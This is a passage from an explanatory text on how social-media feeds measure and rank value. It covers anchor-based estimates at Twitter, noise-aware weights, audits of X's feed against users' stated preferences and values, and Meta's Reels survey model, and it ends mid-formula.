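*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) defines what it means for someone to value an item, then estimates how strongly each action indicates that they do. Twitter didn't start from such a definition when it set the weights it published in 2023. At the time of the study, Milli was an intern at Twitter, Belli worked there and Hardt was a paid consultant.

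### Value as something to measure

Social scientists often have to measure constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as quality of life or socio-economic status. An operationalisation is a rule for measuring a construct, such as using a household's income to represent its socio-economic status. Validity is how well the measurement captures the construct. Income alone is a poor measure of socio-economic status, because a retired couple with a large house and a small pension would be classed as poor.

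In a feed, value is the construct and the weighted sum of predicted actions is the usual operationalisation. Milli and colleagues replaced the sum with a probability:

P(V = 1 | everything the person did with the item)

The variable V is 1 if the person values the item and 0 if not. A platform could train its ranking models to predict the probability that V is 1, and nobody would have to decide how much a reply should count relative to a like. V is a simplification, because a post that changes someone's life counts the same as one that mildly amuses them.

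### The anchor

Logs don't record whether a person valued an item (V), so engineers can't fit a model to V as they would to likes. Milli and colleagues solved this with an anchor, one action for which the designer assumes the probability of value. At Twitter they used "See less often", an option on notifications, and assumed that nobody selects it on a notification they value, so that P(V = 1 | anchor) = 0.

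They then drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the second depends on the first. Arrows run from V to every action except viewing the notifications tab, which people open for many reasons. Other arrows connect the actions, because someone has to click on or open a notification before they can like the post.

The anchor must meet three conditions. It must carry information about value whatever else the person did. It must not influence the other actions, which is plausible if people use it last. And once someone has used it, their earlier clicks must give no further information about value.

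In the simplest network, value is the only thing that affects how often people use the anchor. The probability of value after some action B is then:

P(V = 1 | B) = 1 − P(V = 0) × P(anchor | B) / P(anchor)

The method assumes that people use "See less often" only on notifications they don't value. If people who took action B use it less than average, fewer of their notifications must have been unvalued.

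Here is an invented log of 10,000 notifications, of which people value half:

| | Notifications | Uses of "See less often" | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Clicked | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| Clicked and liked | 500 | 6 | 1.2% |

For likes, the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.40, so a like would make it less probable that the person values the post. For clicks, it gives 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.50, which can't be a probability. The formula fails because people often click to find out what a notification is about and only then decide that they want fewer like it. Clicking therefore depends on value but also directly makes people more likely to use the anchor.

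Fixing this requires adding an arrow from clicking to the anchor in the network, and knowing how often people click on notifications they do and don't value. Milli and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

Suppose people click on 12% of random notifications and 20% of chosen ones. The click rate is 12% for unvalued notifications, so it must be 28% for valued ones to give an average of 20%. Of the 2,000 clicks in the log, 1,400 were on valued notifications and 600 on unvalued ones, so a click indicates value with probability 0.70. All 60 uses of the anchor after a click came from those 600, a rate of 10%. At that rate, six uses after a like imply about 60 unvalued likes out of 500, so a like indicates value with probability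 0.88.

### What the actions indicated

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of interactions by millions of users with Twitter's algorithmically chosen push notifications. Most people received fewer than one of these notifications a day, so the results come from a product that shows people far fewer items than the main feed does. The table gives the estimated probability of value after each action under three versions of the network, before the researchers replaced negative estimates with zero.

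| Action | Value is the only link between actions | Some actions require others | Clicking and opening also affect the anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning off notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicking in the notifications tab | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opening from the phone's home screen | −0.37 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watching a video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
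| Liking | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Staying on the post for over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quoting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is the full model. In it, a reply is slightly weaker evidence of value than a like, although X's current formula weights replies ten times as heavily. Staying on a post for over 20 seconds is stronger evidence than either, which counts against treating all passive signals as inferior. (These people had already chosen to click or open, so the figure may not apply to someone who pauses while scrolling.)

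The model also learns from combinations of actions. If someone opens a notification from the home screen and then spends a long time in the app, the probability of value is 0.906. If they click on the notification in the notifications tab and then spend a long time in the app, the probability is 0.641. Milli and colleagues explain that people in the tab were already using Twitter, so the notification deserves less credit for their time. A weighted sum would add the same amount for time spent in both cases.

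### How the researchers judged validity

To evaluate their measure of value, Milli and colleagues used a handbook on psychological and educational testing, which lists five kinds of evidence. They did not judge the measure by engagement because, if value and engagement differ, a good measure of value might well reduce engagement.

The researchers tested only the internal structure, meaning whether the measured quantities relate to each other as theory predicts. They expected every action other than turning off notifications to raise the probability of value above the starting 0.5, and a like to raise it more than a click. The full model passed, but the evidence is weakened because they added the arrows from clicking and opening after an earlier version had failed the same test. They also had a separate reason for adding the arrows, since the data showed that people were more likely to use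 "See less often" after clicking or opening.

The other four kinds of evidence would have required more work. Evidence about content concerns whether the available actions provide enough information to infer value at all. Evidence about cognitive processes would come from asking people why they act as they do. Milli and colleagues considered such reasons when they rejected the like as an anchor, since people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Evidence from other variables could include whether the estimates predict survey answers, and evidence about consequences could include whether more people complain or leave once a platform ranks by the measure.

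### When the assumptions fail

Few people may use the anchor, but this alone does little harm because the method relies on ratios. If only a tenth as many people knew about "See less often", and they were typical users, every count in the last column of figures would fall by the same factor, and the estimates would be noisier but otherwise unchanged. In the invented log, the estimate for likes is based on six uses of the anchor. With four or eight, it would have been 0.92 or 0.84.

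A bigger problem arises if the people who skip the anchor differ from those who use it. Suppose the log also has 200 replies, two of them from people who used "See less often". At the 10% rate, 20 of the replies were unvalued and the probability is 0.90. But people who reply in anger may want to keep arguing, and so may not ask for fewer such posts. If only 2% of people who reply to posts they don't value use "See less often", 100 of the replies were unvalued and the probability is 0.50. The estimate of 0.93 for replies at Twitter could therefore count many angry replies as valued, although Milli and colleagues had given anger as a reason to distrust engagement. The perfect score for quoting may also be too high, because people sometimes quote posts to mock them.

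People may also use the anchor for other reasons, perhaps because they value a post but don't want it on their phone's home screen. If one in ten uses in the invented log fell on valued notifications, the estimate for likes would rise from 0.88 to 0.91, and at one in five it would be 0.95. These errors are modest, but the figures hold only if such uses are unrelated to liking. Milli and colleagues give no user research on why people select "See less often", although they recommend such research for any measure of value.

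Errors in the assumed structure are more damaging. Some produce impossible probabilities, which warn the researcher that something is wrong. The full model's −0.07 for turning off notifications is an example, and it suggests that the model's structure is still slightly wrong. Other errors produce numbers that are possible. The first calculation from the log gave 0.40 for likes, and a researcher would notice the mistake only by expecting likes to indicate value.

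The comparison with random notifications may be the method's weakest part. If people valued 20% of the random notifications in the invented example instead of none, the estimate for clicks would rise from 0.70 to 0.83 and the estimate for likes from 0.88 to 0.93. Milli and colleagues also warn that if Twitter's algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click more on the notifications it chose even if they valued them no more, and the method would count the extra clicks as a sign of value. The anchor can't correct this bias, because the method estimates the value of a click from the comparison with random notifications before it uses the anchor.

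### Choosing weights when predictions are noisy

Even perfect estimates of what each action indicates wouldn't settle how to rank posts. A platform has to rank them before anyone has acted, so it relies on predictions, and some actions are harder to predict than others. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg keep the ordinary weighted sum and ask which weights are best. They argue that weights are easier for designers to interpret than a model of hidden value, and that people may be better than such models at allowing for creators who game the system.

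They judge each action by its value-faithfulness and noise (the variance of the prediction error), both discussed earlier with TikTok's formula. They also judge it by its strategy-robustness, which is how hard it is for creators to provoke the action without improving their content.

In the model, one user sees two creators' items, and the user's benefit is the probability that the better item ranks first. Without gaming, this probability is:

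Φ( Σⱼ wⱼFⱼ / √(2 Σⱼ wⱼ²σⱼ²) )

wⱼ is the weight on action j, Fⱼ is its faithfulness, and σⱼ² is its noise. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. The numerator is the better item's average lead in score, and the denominator is the typical random error in that lead. The probability is highest when each weight is proportional to Fⱼ/σⱼ², the same rule that applied to TikTok's likes and comments.

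Suppose a platform predicts clicks and recommendations to friends. The predicted chance of a click is 1 percentage point higher for the better post, with a variance of 1. The predicted chance of a recommendation is 2 points higher, with a variance of 6, because people rarely recommend anything and the model has few examples to learn from. Recommendations are twice as faithful, but the rule divides each difference by its variance. Clicks get a weight of 1/1 and recommendations get 2/6, so clicks should count three times as much.

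| Weights | Click : recommendation | Better post ranks first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations only | 0 : 1 | 72% |
| Clicks only | 1 : 0 | 76% |
| Proportional to faithfulness | 1 : 2 | 76% |
| Optimal | 3 : 1 | 82% |

Weighting by faithfulness alone does no better here than ignoring recommendations altogether. The noisy prediction still helps, provided its weight is small enough.

Simulations with more than two items supported the rule when all valued items drew similar predicted responses. When some valued items drew more clicks and recommendations than others, the best weights in the simulation were clearly different from the formula's.

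### Creators who chase the signal

The second part of the model lets creators respond to the weights. Each creator can spend effort on raising a predicted action, for example by writing a misleading headline to get clicks, and the cost grows with the square of the effort. When neither creator can gain by changing strategy, both put the same effort into action j:

effort on j = f × wⱼ / Aⱼ

Aⱼ is the action's strategy-robustness, and f is how much a slightly higher score improves a creator's chance of ranking first. At the same weight, creators put half as much effort into an action that is twice as hard to manipulate.

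Because both creators make the same effort, their efforts cancel out and the order of the two items doesn't change. In the model, the best weights for users therefore stay the same however easy an action is to game. But creators waste effort keeping up with each other, so they are better off when actions are faithful and hard to manipulate. They waste the most effort when predictions are moderately noisy. If predictions are very noisy, the ranking is mostly luck and effort is pointless, and if they are very accurate, a little effort is unlikely to close the gap between the items.

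The result for users depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that all creators find clickbait equally easy to produce, whether they are a careful newspaper or a content farm. If the content farm finds it easier, it will put in more effort and can outrank the better item. The second is that effort doesn't change an item's value. Milli and colleagues note that the result would fail if effort improved quality. But BuzzFeed and political parties complained to Facebook that the weights had made the content itself worse, which can harm users even if the order of the posts stays the same.

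### A test on Facebook links

To try out the optimal weights, Milli and colleagues used a dataset of about 70 million web links shared publicly on Facebook, with counts of the six reactions to each. They ranked links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month, which accounted for 90% of all link views in the data. They had no surveys to measure value, so they used the "love" reaction as a simple anchor, treating it as worth 1 and any other reaction as worth its correlation with "love".

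They compared three sets of weights. The first used faithfulness only, and the second divided faithfulness by noise, as the theory recommends. The third was Facebook's own at the time, with 1 for a like and 5 for every other reaction. To measure noise, they re-estimated the reaction rates on 100 random resamples of the data and recorded how much the estimates varied. They set the first two sets using each month's data, then ranked the next month's links.

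The weights that accounted for noise produced the most value. They also led to less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's fact-checkers, and to links from higher-quality websites. They favoured "love" and "wow", while the weights based on faithfulness alone favoured "love" and "like". The paper shows the size of these improvements only in charts.

The value result supports the correction for noise, but it can't show that "love" measures value, because the researchers used the same definition of value to set the weights and to score the rankings. The findings on misinformation and quality are more informative, since neither was part of that definition. The researchers ran no live test, used the same ranking for every user, and took the predicted reaction rates from the same month as the reactions they were meant to predict. Some of the noise came from random errors that Facebook had added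 to the counts to protect privacy, with a standard deviation of 22 for likes and 10 for the other reactions. Facebook's engineers don't face these errors, so their optimal weights might be higher for likes.

A platform could measure faithfulness better by surveying people about which posts they value. Facebook's leaked documents show that surveys can also measure value to someone other than the reader. According to one document quoted by Milli and colleagues, the base weights for meaningful social interactions came from experiments that "measure value to the originator/producer (of the content)". If so, the points in Facebook's formula started from what an interaction was worth to the person who posted, although the company presented the score as value to the reader.

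### Whether platforms use these methods

No platform is publicly known to rank content by either method. The 2021 paper includes thanks to a colleague for help in applying the approach "at scale at Twitter", but it reports only estimates, not whether Twitter used them to choose notifications.

Later work at Twitter on the same product used a different goal. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Should I send this notification?* a system that decides whether to send a notification at all. It maximises the expected value of:

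Σᵢ γⁱyᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the user opens notification i and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor. If γ were 0, the system would always send, because an unsent notification cannot be opened. With a positive γ, later opens also count, so the system withholds a dull notification when sending it might make the user more likely to ignore the next one. In a live test, the system sent fewer notifications than the existing one and got a higher open rate, with the same level of engagement on Twitter.

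O'Brien and colleagues concede that opening a notification doesn't guarantee the user gets value from it. In the 2021 estimates, an open was among the weakest signs of value, at 0.69. Twitter judged the new system by daily active users, the number of people who kept notifications on, and the open rate, so it would have been unlikely to launch a method that improved estimated value without raising any of these.

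X's *Notifications Recommendations*, an undated help page, describes ranking notifications by the predicted chance that a user will open them and engage with the post, with penalties for likely dislikes and abuse reports. The page lists "See less often" among the preferences that personalise notifications. It doesn't mention estimating hidden value, though X could have tested this without saying so.

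Researchers outside the companies see little change in feeds either. *Alexandria* (2025) cites the 2021 study but describes today's rankings as still based on engagement, a proxy for satisfaction and ultimately revenue. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that engagement signals, rather than any explicit system of values, mainly determine what feeds show.

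## Tests of X's feed against what users say they want

Milli, Belli and Hardt inferred value from what people did on Twitter. Other researchers have since asked users directly about individual posts or about what matters to them in life, and compared their answers with what the feed ranked highest. A theoretical model helps explain why the feed's ranking could differ from users' answers even on a platform run only to please its users.

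### Two selves and one set of clicks

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest has nearly emptied the bowl, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The host can't tell from the bowl whether the guest loves chips or is hoping the host will put them somewhere else.

In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep it there too long. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains and losses:

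benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average worth of a post to the reflective self, and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in that time. After each post, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. It gains nothing from any further post and loses W. The impulsive self likes a given post with probability p, which keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) posts on average. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away.

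Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The reflective self then wants five posts. In this invented case, the platform picks content with more and more pull on the impulsive self and changes nothing else:

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

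Visits are longest, at 15 posts, when p is 10/11, and the benefit is then zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull changes, visits are always longest at the point where the benefit is zero. A platform that tracked visit length would see it grow steadily until the user suddenly quit.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the impulsive self plays no part and better posts raise q to 13/14, visits again average 14 posts, but the benefit is 28 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by visit length. Posts that are hard to resist may also be better, so pull isn't always bad. If v rises with p, from 3 towards 4, the benefit peaks at about 11.5, with visits of about six posts. If the platform maximised visit length instead, visits would reach almost 20 posts and the benefit would fall to zero.

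Companies that judge changes by retention can still have this problem, even though in the model the reflective self decides whether to come back. The user in the table comes back whether the benefit is 10 or 1, so retention doesn't change until almost all the benefit is gone. Across millions of users with different values of p, retention would fall gradually as one person after another reached zero. By then, many of those who stayed could have lost most of what they used to get from the feed.

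All this assumes that only the reflective self's preferences count. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is fun would say that the impulsive self's enjoyment counts too. The model also assumes that people accurately estimate how much they will gain from a visit, and it leaves out how past use can change what a person later wants, which is part of what makes a substance addictive. To find out whether a real feed has this problem, a researcher needs evidence of what people want besides their behaviour, and the obvious way to get it is to ask them.

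### What 806 people said about their tweets

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested Twitter's feed against what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and at the same moment collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

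Each participant then answered questions about the tweets from both sets, which were mixed together in random order. The questions covered the emotions the tweet's author expressed, the emotions the participant felt, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, participants also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the side they opposed, and how it made them feel about each side. Because everyone rated tweets from both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

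The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings typically vary.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
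| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

As a rough guide, if the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, and the reader would want it more about 52% of the time. Among political tweets, the reader would prefer the ranked one only about 45% of the time. The ranking therefore changed the feed's tone a lot but had very little effect on how much readers wanted the tweets, except for political tweets, which they wanted slightly less.

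The ranked feed left readers feeling more of all four emotions in the survey. Happiness rose by 0.12 SD, but so did anxiety, and anger rose by more than twice as much. The researchers had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test changes for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back.

In earlier internal A/B tests at Twitter, people spent more time on the service when they had the ranked feed. Together with the survey answers, this fits what the two-selves model predicts when a platform makes its content more tempting. The evidence is not conclusive, because Twitter measured time spent in separate experiments, and participants in the audit answered questions about individual tweets, not about whether a visit had been worthwhile. Participants may also have said they didn't want angry political tweets just because that seemed the respectable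 answer.

The participants were younger than Twitter's American users and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a 2020 national survey). Their politics could have affected how they rated the tweets themselves, so the researchers put the same questions to the language model GPT-4 and got similar results. The ranking also influences the chronological feed used as the baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors learn to write the kind of tweets it promotes. If the ranking has already made the chronological feed angrier, as it may have, the comparison would understate the ranking's effect.

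### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want to see them. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly 20 that each person had rated, breaking ties at random.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, in both the tweets and readers' reactions. It was also less partisan and hostile, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while those attacking the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the two feeds.

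This complicates the idea that people are angry on impulse but fair-minded when they reflect. Agan and colleagues had earlier found that engagement ranking on Facebook showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups. They suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, so asking them to reflect wouldn't remove it.

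The third feed could use only tweets that one of the other two had selected. Those 20 tweets may have included few polite ones from political opponents, especially since Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the 20. If the feed had been able to draw on all of Twitter, people might have accepted more tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues did not preregister this part of their work, and they treat it as exploratory.

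### Comparing the feed with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their principles instead of about individual posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, a sample that matched the national population on ethnicity, gender and party. Each person filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and independent thought. A browser extension collected their For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

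"Values" here are principles that guide someone's life, which differ from the value of a post to its reader. A person who cares deeply about tradition may find football clips most valuable. A furious post about cruelty to refugees could count as expressing concern for others. How well a post matches a person's principles is therefore another proxy for whether they find it worth seeing, though it doesn't depend on clicks.

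The researchers took the posts from followed accounts and estimated which values made X more likely to promote a post into the For You feed. Tradition, following rules and the security of society had the strongest positive effects. Posts expressing caring, dependability, concern for people in general or protection of nature were less likely to appear. The researchers then compared each person's own ranking of the 19 values with the order in which the feed favoured them, using Spearman's rank correlation:

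ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's positions on the two lists, and n is 19. Identical lists give 1, reversed lists give −1 and unrelated lists give about 0. On average, people's values had a correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values the feed amplified (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132).

These numbers are easier to judge as places on the list. If two lists were unrelated, a value's positions on them would typically differ by 7.7 places (the square root of the average squared difference). The typical difference from a person's own list was about 6.5 places for followed accounts and about 8.3 for amplification, so the feed's order was slightly further from people's own values than a random order would be. The effect is small, but if the feed had learned to rank by what people care about,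 the correlation should have been positive.

The averages hide a difference between the parties:

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values the feed amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

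The replication, also preregistered, confirmed the misalignment for Democrats and the gap between the parties, but did not confirm any misalignment for Republicans. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a first-person article about the research, describes the amplified content as more than four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans. That ratio fits the main study, but it is meaningless in the replication because the Republican figure changes sign. The difference between the two correlations, about 0.2 in both studies, is a better summary.

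Users didn't seem to notice much of this. When asked which values they thought the feed amplified, users in both parties gave answers that correlated positively with their own values, at 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats.

### Are replies to blame?

Epstein and colleagues suggest that X wrongly treats replies as a sign that users want more posts of the same kind. People mostly like and repost posts that match their values, but they also reply to posts to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions, but X's formula weights a predicted reply much more heavily than a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post about border security may therefore be shown more posts like it, and arguing with those may lead X to show still more.

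Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the university institute that helped fund the research, goes further and says people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The correlations in the table don't support this. Likes and reposts made up the great majority of interactions, and both were clearly aligned with people's values.

The evidence about replies is limited. The 961 interactions with value labels came from 149 people, and if 6.8% were replies, there were only about 65 replies across both parties. The correlations for replies are also close to zero. They show that replies are a worse guide to people's values than likes are, but they provide little evidence that people mostly reply to what they oppose.

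The weight X gave replies in autumn 2024 is also uncertain. Epstein and colleagues cite the 2023 ratio, which gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, but X hasn't published the ratio it used at the time.

The study is also observational. The researchers recorded what X did without changing anything, so another part of the formula could have produced the same pattern. Popular posts across X tended to express values closer to Republicans', so a feed that favoured popular posts would suit Democrats less even if they never replied to anything. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the gap might come from the mix of content on X or from psychological differences between the parties, and that he didn't want to speculate. The Fast Company article calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun", but the research paper says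 future work must test the explanation causally.

The word "learned" is also hard to justify, because the main regression pooled posts from many users and so describes which values X's feed favours on average. If most people rank caring near the top of their values, a feed that demotes posts about caring will conflict with most people's values even if X treats every user identically. Showing that X responds to one person's angry replies would require following that person's feed over time, or changing the reply weight for a random group of users.

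Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a separate experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching back to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The experiment compared whole feeds, so it can't isolate the effect of replies. The results suggest that people's answers about politics depend partly on the feed they have been using, which makes those answers a less independent check on that feed.

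### The bonus for friends' posts

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on August 18, 2026, the day after the study came out, that the pattern was "no longer true". He said X had known that its reply predictions were the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), because people who replied angrily to such posts were shown more of them. The previous month, he said, X had given those predictions "a 15x boost" on friends' posts, which had cut ragebait by about 90%.

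The first half of this is more useful because someone who ran the product, with data that Epstein and colleagues lacked, confirmed the mechanism they could only infer. He had no obvious reason to invent a flaw in his own feed, although describing one made the repair sound more impressive.

In July, Bier had introduced the same change as a "small tweak" for mutuals (people who follow each other), according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). He explained that the system had been missing data about these relationships, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt like a "battleground" among strangers.

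The published code doesn't match the figure of 15 times. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which quadruples it to 20. Bier may have been thinking of the 15 that X adds. The bonus applies only to original posts by mutuals, not to their replies or reposts. It raises only the reply term, so a mutual's post that nobody is likely to answer gains almost nothing.

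The bonus doesn't lower the score of ragebait. A stranger's post with a 3% chance of an angry reply still gets 0.15 points from that prediction. A friend's post with a 1% chance of a reply used to get 0.05 points and now gets 0.20, so it can rank above the stranger's post. This helps people whose friends post often, but someone who uses X mainly to follow news outlets and politicians, few of whom follow back, would see little change.

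A 90% reduction in ragebait would be remarkably large for a change of this kind. Bier didn't explain how X identifies ragebait, how long it measured the effect or whether it used a comparison group. No outside researcher appears to have checked the claim, and X didn't respond to 404 Media's request for comment. Researchers could test the claim by collecting feeds again with the same browser extension. Even if Bier is right, the study's results would still hold for the feed of autumn 2024.

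### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

X's remedy still uses a predicted action to decide what people see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who include several of the PNAS study's researchers, tried replacing the actions with principles that users choose. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight, which can be positive to see more of it or negative to see less, and the system sorts posts by a score that combines the labels and weights. This resembles an ordinary scoring formula, but the user sets the weights and the system doesn't need to predict clicks.

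Two experiments tested re-ranking by users' values on people's own X feeds, one with 141 participants and one with 250. In the first, a questionnaire about values set the weights. In the second, participants set them with sliders and watched the feed change. Each person then saw the re-ranked feed and X's original without labels and had to pick the one that matched their chosen values.

Participants chose correctly 72.6% of the time with one value active and 61.5% with several. Guessing would give 50%. If everyone either recognised the feed or guessed, about 45% recognised it with one value and 23% with several. People stayed above chance even with all 19 sliders in use. But detailed control is less helpful if most people can't see its effect, so a platform might do better with a few sliders than with 19.

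Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in 188 re-ranked feeds with X's order, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. On their project page, the researchers conclude that current algorithms fundamentally do not reflect users' desired values. That conclusion is too strong to rest on this figure alone, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a τ of about zero. The figure shows that X's order is almost unrelated to the order users chose, but it doesn't show that X's order works against users.

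Users may also recognise a feed without preferring it. Someone can correctly identify the feed full of posts about caring and still find it dull after a week. The experiments don't show whether people would keep using such a feed, which is the first thing a platform would want to know. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point to early evidence that moving posts with anti-democratic attitudes down the feed did not measurably reduce engagement. But re-ranking by values changes nearly the whole order of the feed, not just the position of one type of post.

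The main objection to a feed built around people's values is that it could become an echo chamber, where they only see views like their own. Epstein accepts this, and told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" would be "a very scary and dark reality". But he argued that choosing values in advance makes people stop and think, and that many would probably choose varied content, though he said he had no data for this. The only relevant results here are from the 2023 audit, in which using people's stated preferences removed tweets by their political opponents. Values aren't the same as party loyalties, though, so someone who asks for more posts about caring could get them from both sides, if both sides write them and the language model identifies them.

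One possible answer is to promote "bridging" content, which appeals to people across political divides. Stanford HAI and Fast Company Middle East both mention this approach, which would give weight to something other than each user's own wishes. Milli and colleagues tried a mild version on the tweets they collected in 2023. They still ranked by stated preference, but when a reader gave several tweets the same answer, they put the ones without hostility towards political opponents first. Ties were bound to be common, since each reader had only three possible answers for about 20 tweets. The resulting feed had far less hostility than either Twitter's ranking or the chronological feed, and it didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

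## Facebook Reels: training on answers to a survey

Milli and colleagues could rank tweets by what people said they wanted because each participant had answered questions about nearly all of them. To do the same, a platform would need an answer for every video it might show, and few people will answer more than one question a day. For Reels, Facebook's short videos, Meta surveys a small share of viewers and trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, much as YouTube does with its star ratings. Meta described this model, called the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, in January 2026.

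### From one question to a ranking score

Meta asks people in a random share of viewing sessions one question about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It collects thousands of answers a day, on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights them to correct for uneven sampling and for differences in who responds, then reduces each answer to yes or no. This makes the answers easier to model and removes some noise, since one person's 4 may be another's 5. It also removes the difference between ratings on the same side of the cutoff, and Meta doesn't say what the cutoff is.

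A small model then learns to predict the yes-or-no answer. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions, along with features describing the video and the user's behaviour and interests. Meta calls its output, q, the probability that the user is "satisfied" with the video, although the survey asked about interests.

Finally, q enters the formula that Meta uses in the last stage of ranking. Meta hasn't published this formula, but in the simplest version q is one more term in the weighted sum:

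score(c) = Σₖ wₖpₖ(c) + w_q q(c)

Videos with high predicted interest get what Meta calls "a modest boost", and those with low predicted interest move down. Meta also uses the model earlier, when it gathers candidate videos. It rebuilds each user's profile of interests from the survey data and trains some of the candidate-gathering models to match UTIS's predictions. This earlier use could matter as much as the boost, because the final formula can only reorder the candidates it receives.

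### Few answers, and not from everyone

Meta doesn't publish its response rate, but Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, does. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that people answer fewer than 2% of these questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, while nearly every view produces some watch time.

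The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 500 enthusiasts and 500 casual viewers about the same video. Of the enthusiasts, 10% answer, and 40 of those 50 say that it matches their interests. Only 2% of the casual viewers answer, and three of those ten say yes. The raw result is 43 out of 60, or 72%. The usual correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each answer by the chance of getting it:

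corrected share = Σᵢ (yᵢ/aᵢ) / Σᵢ (1/aᵢ)

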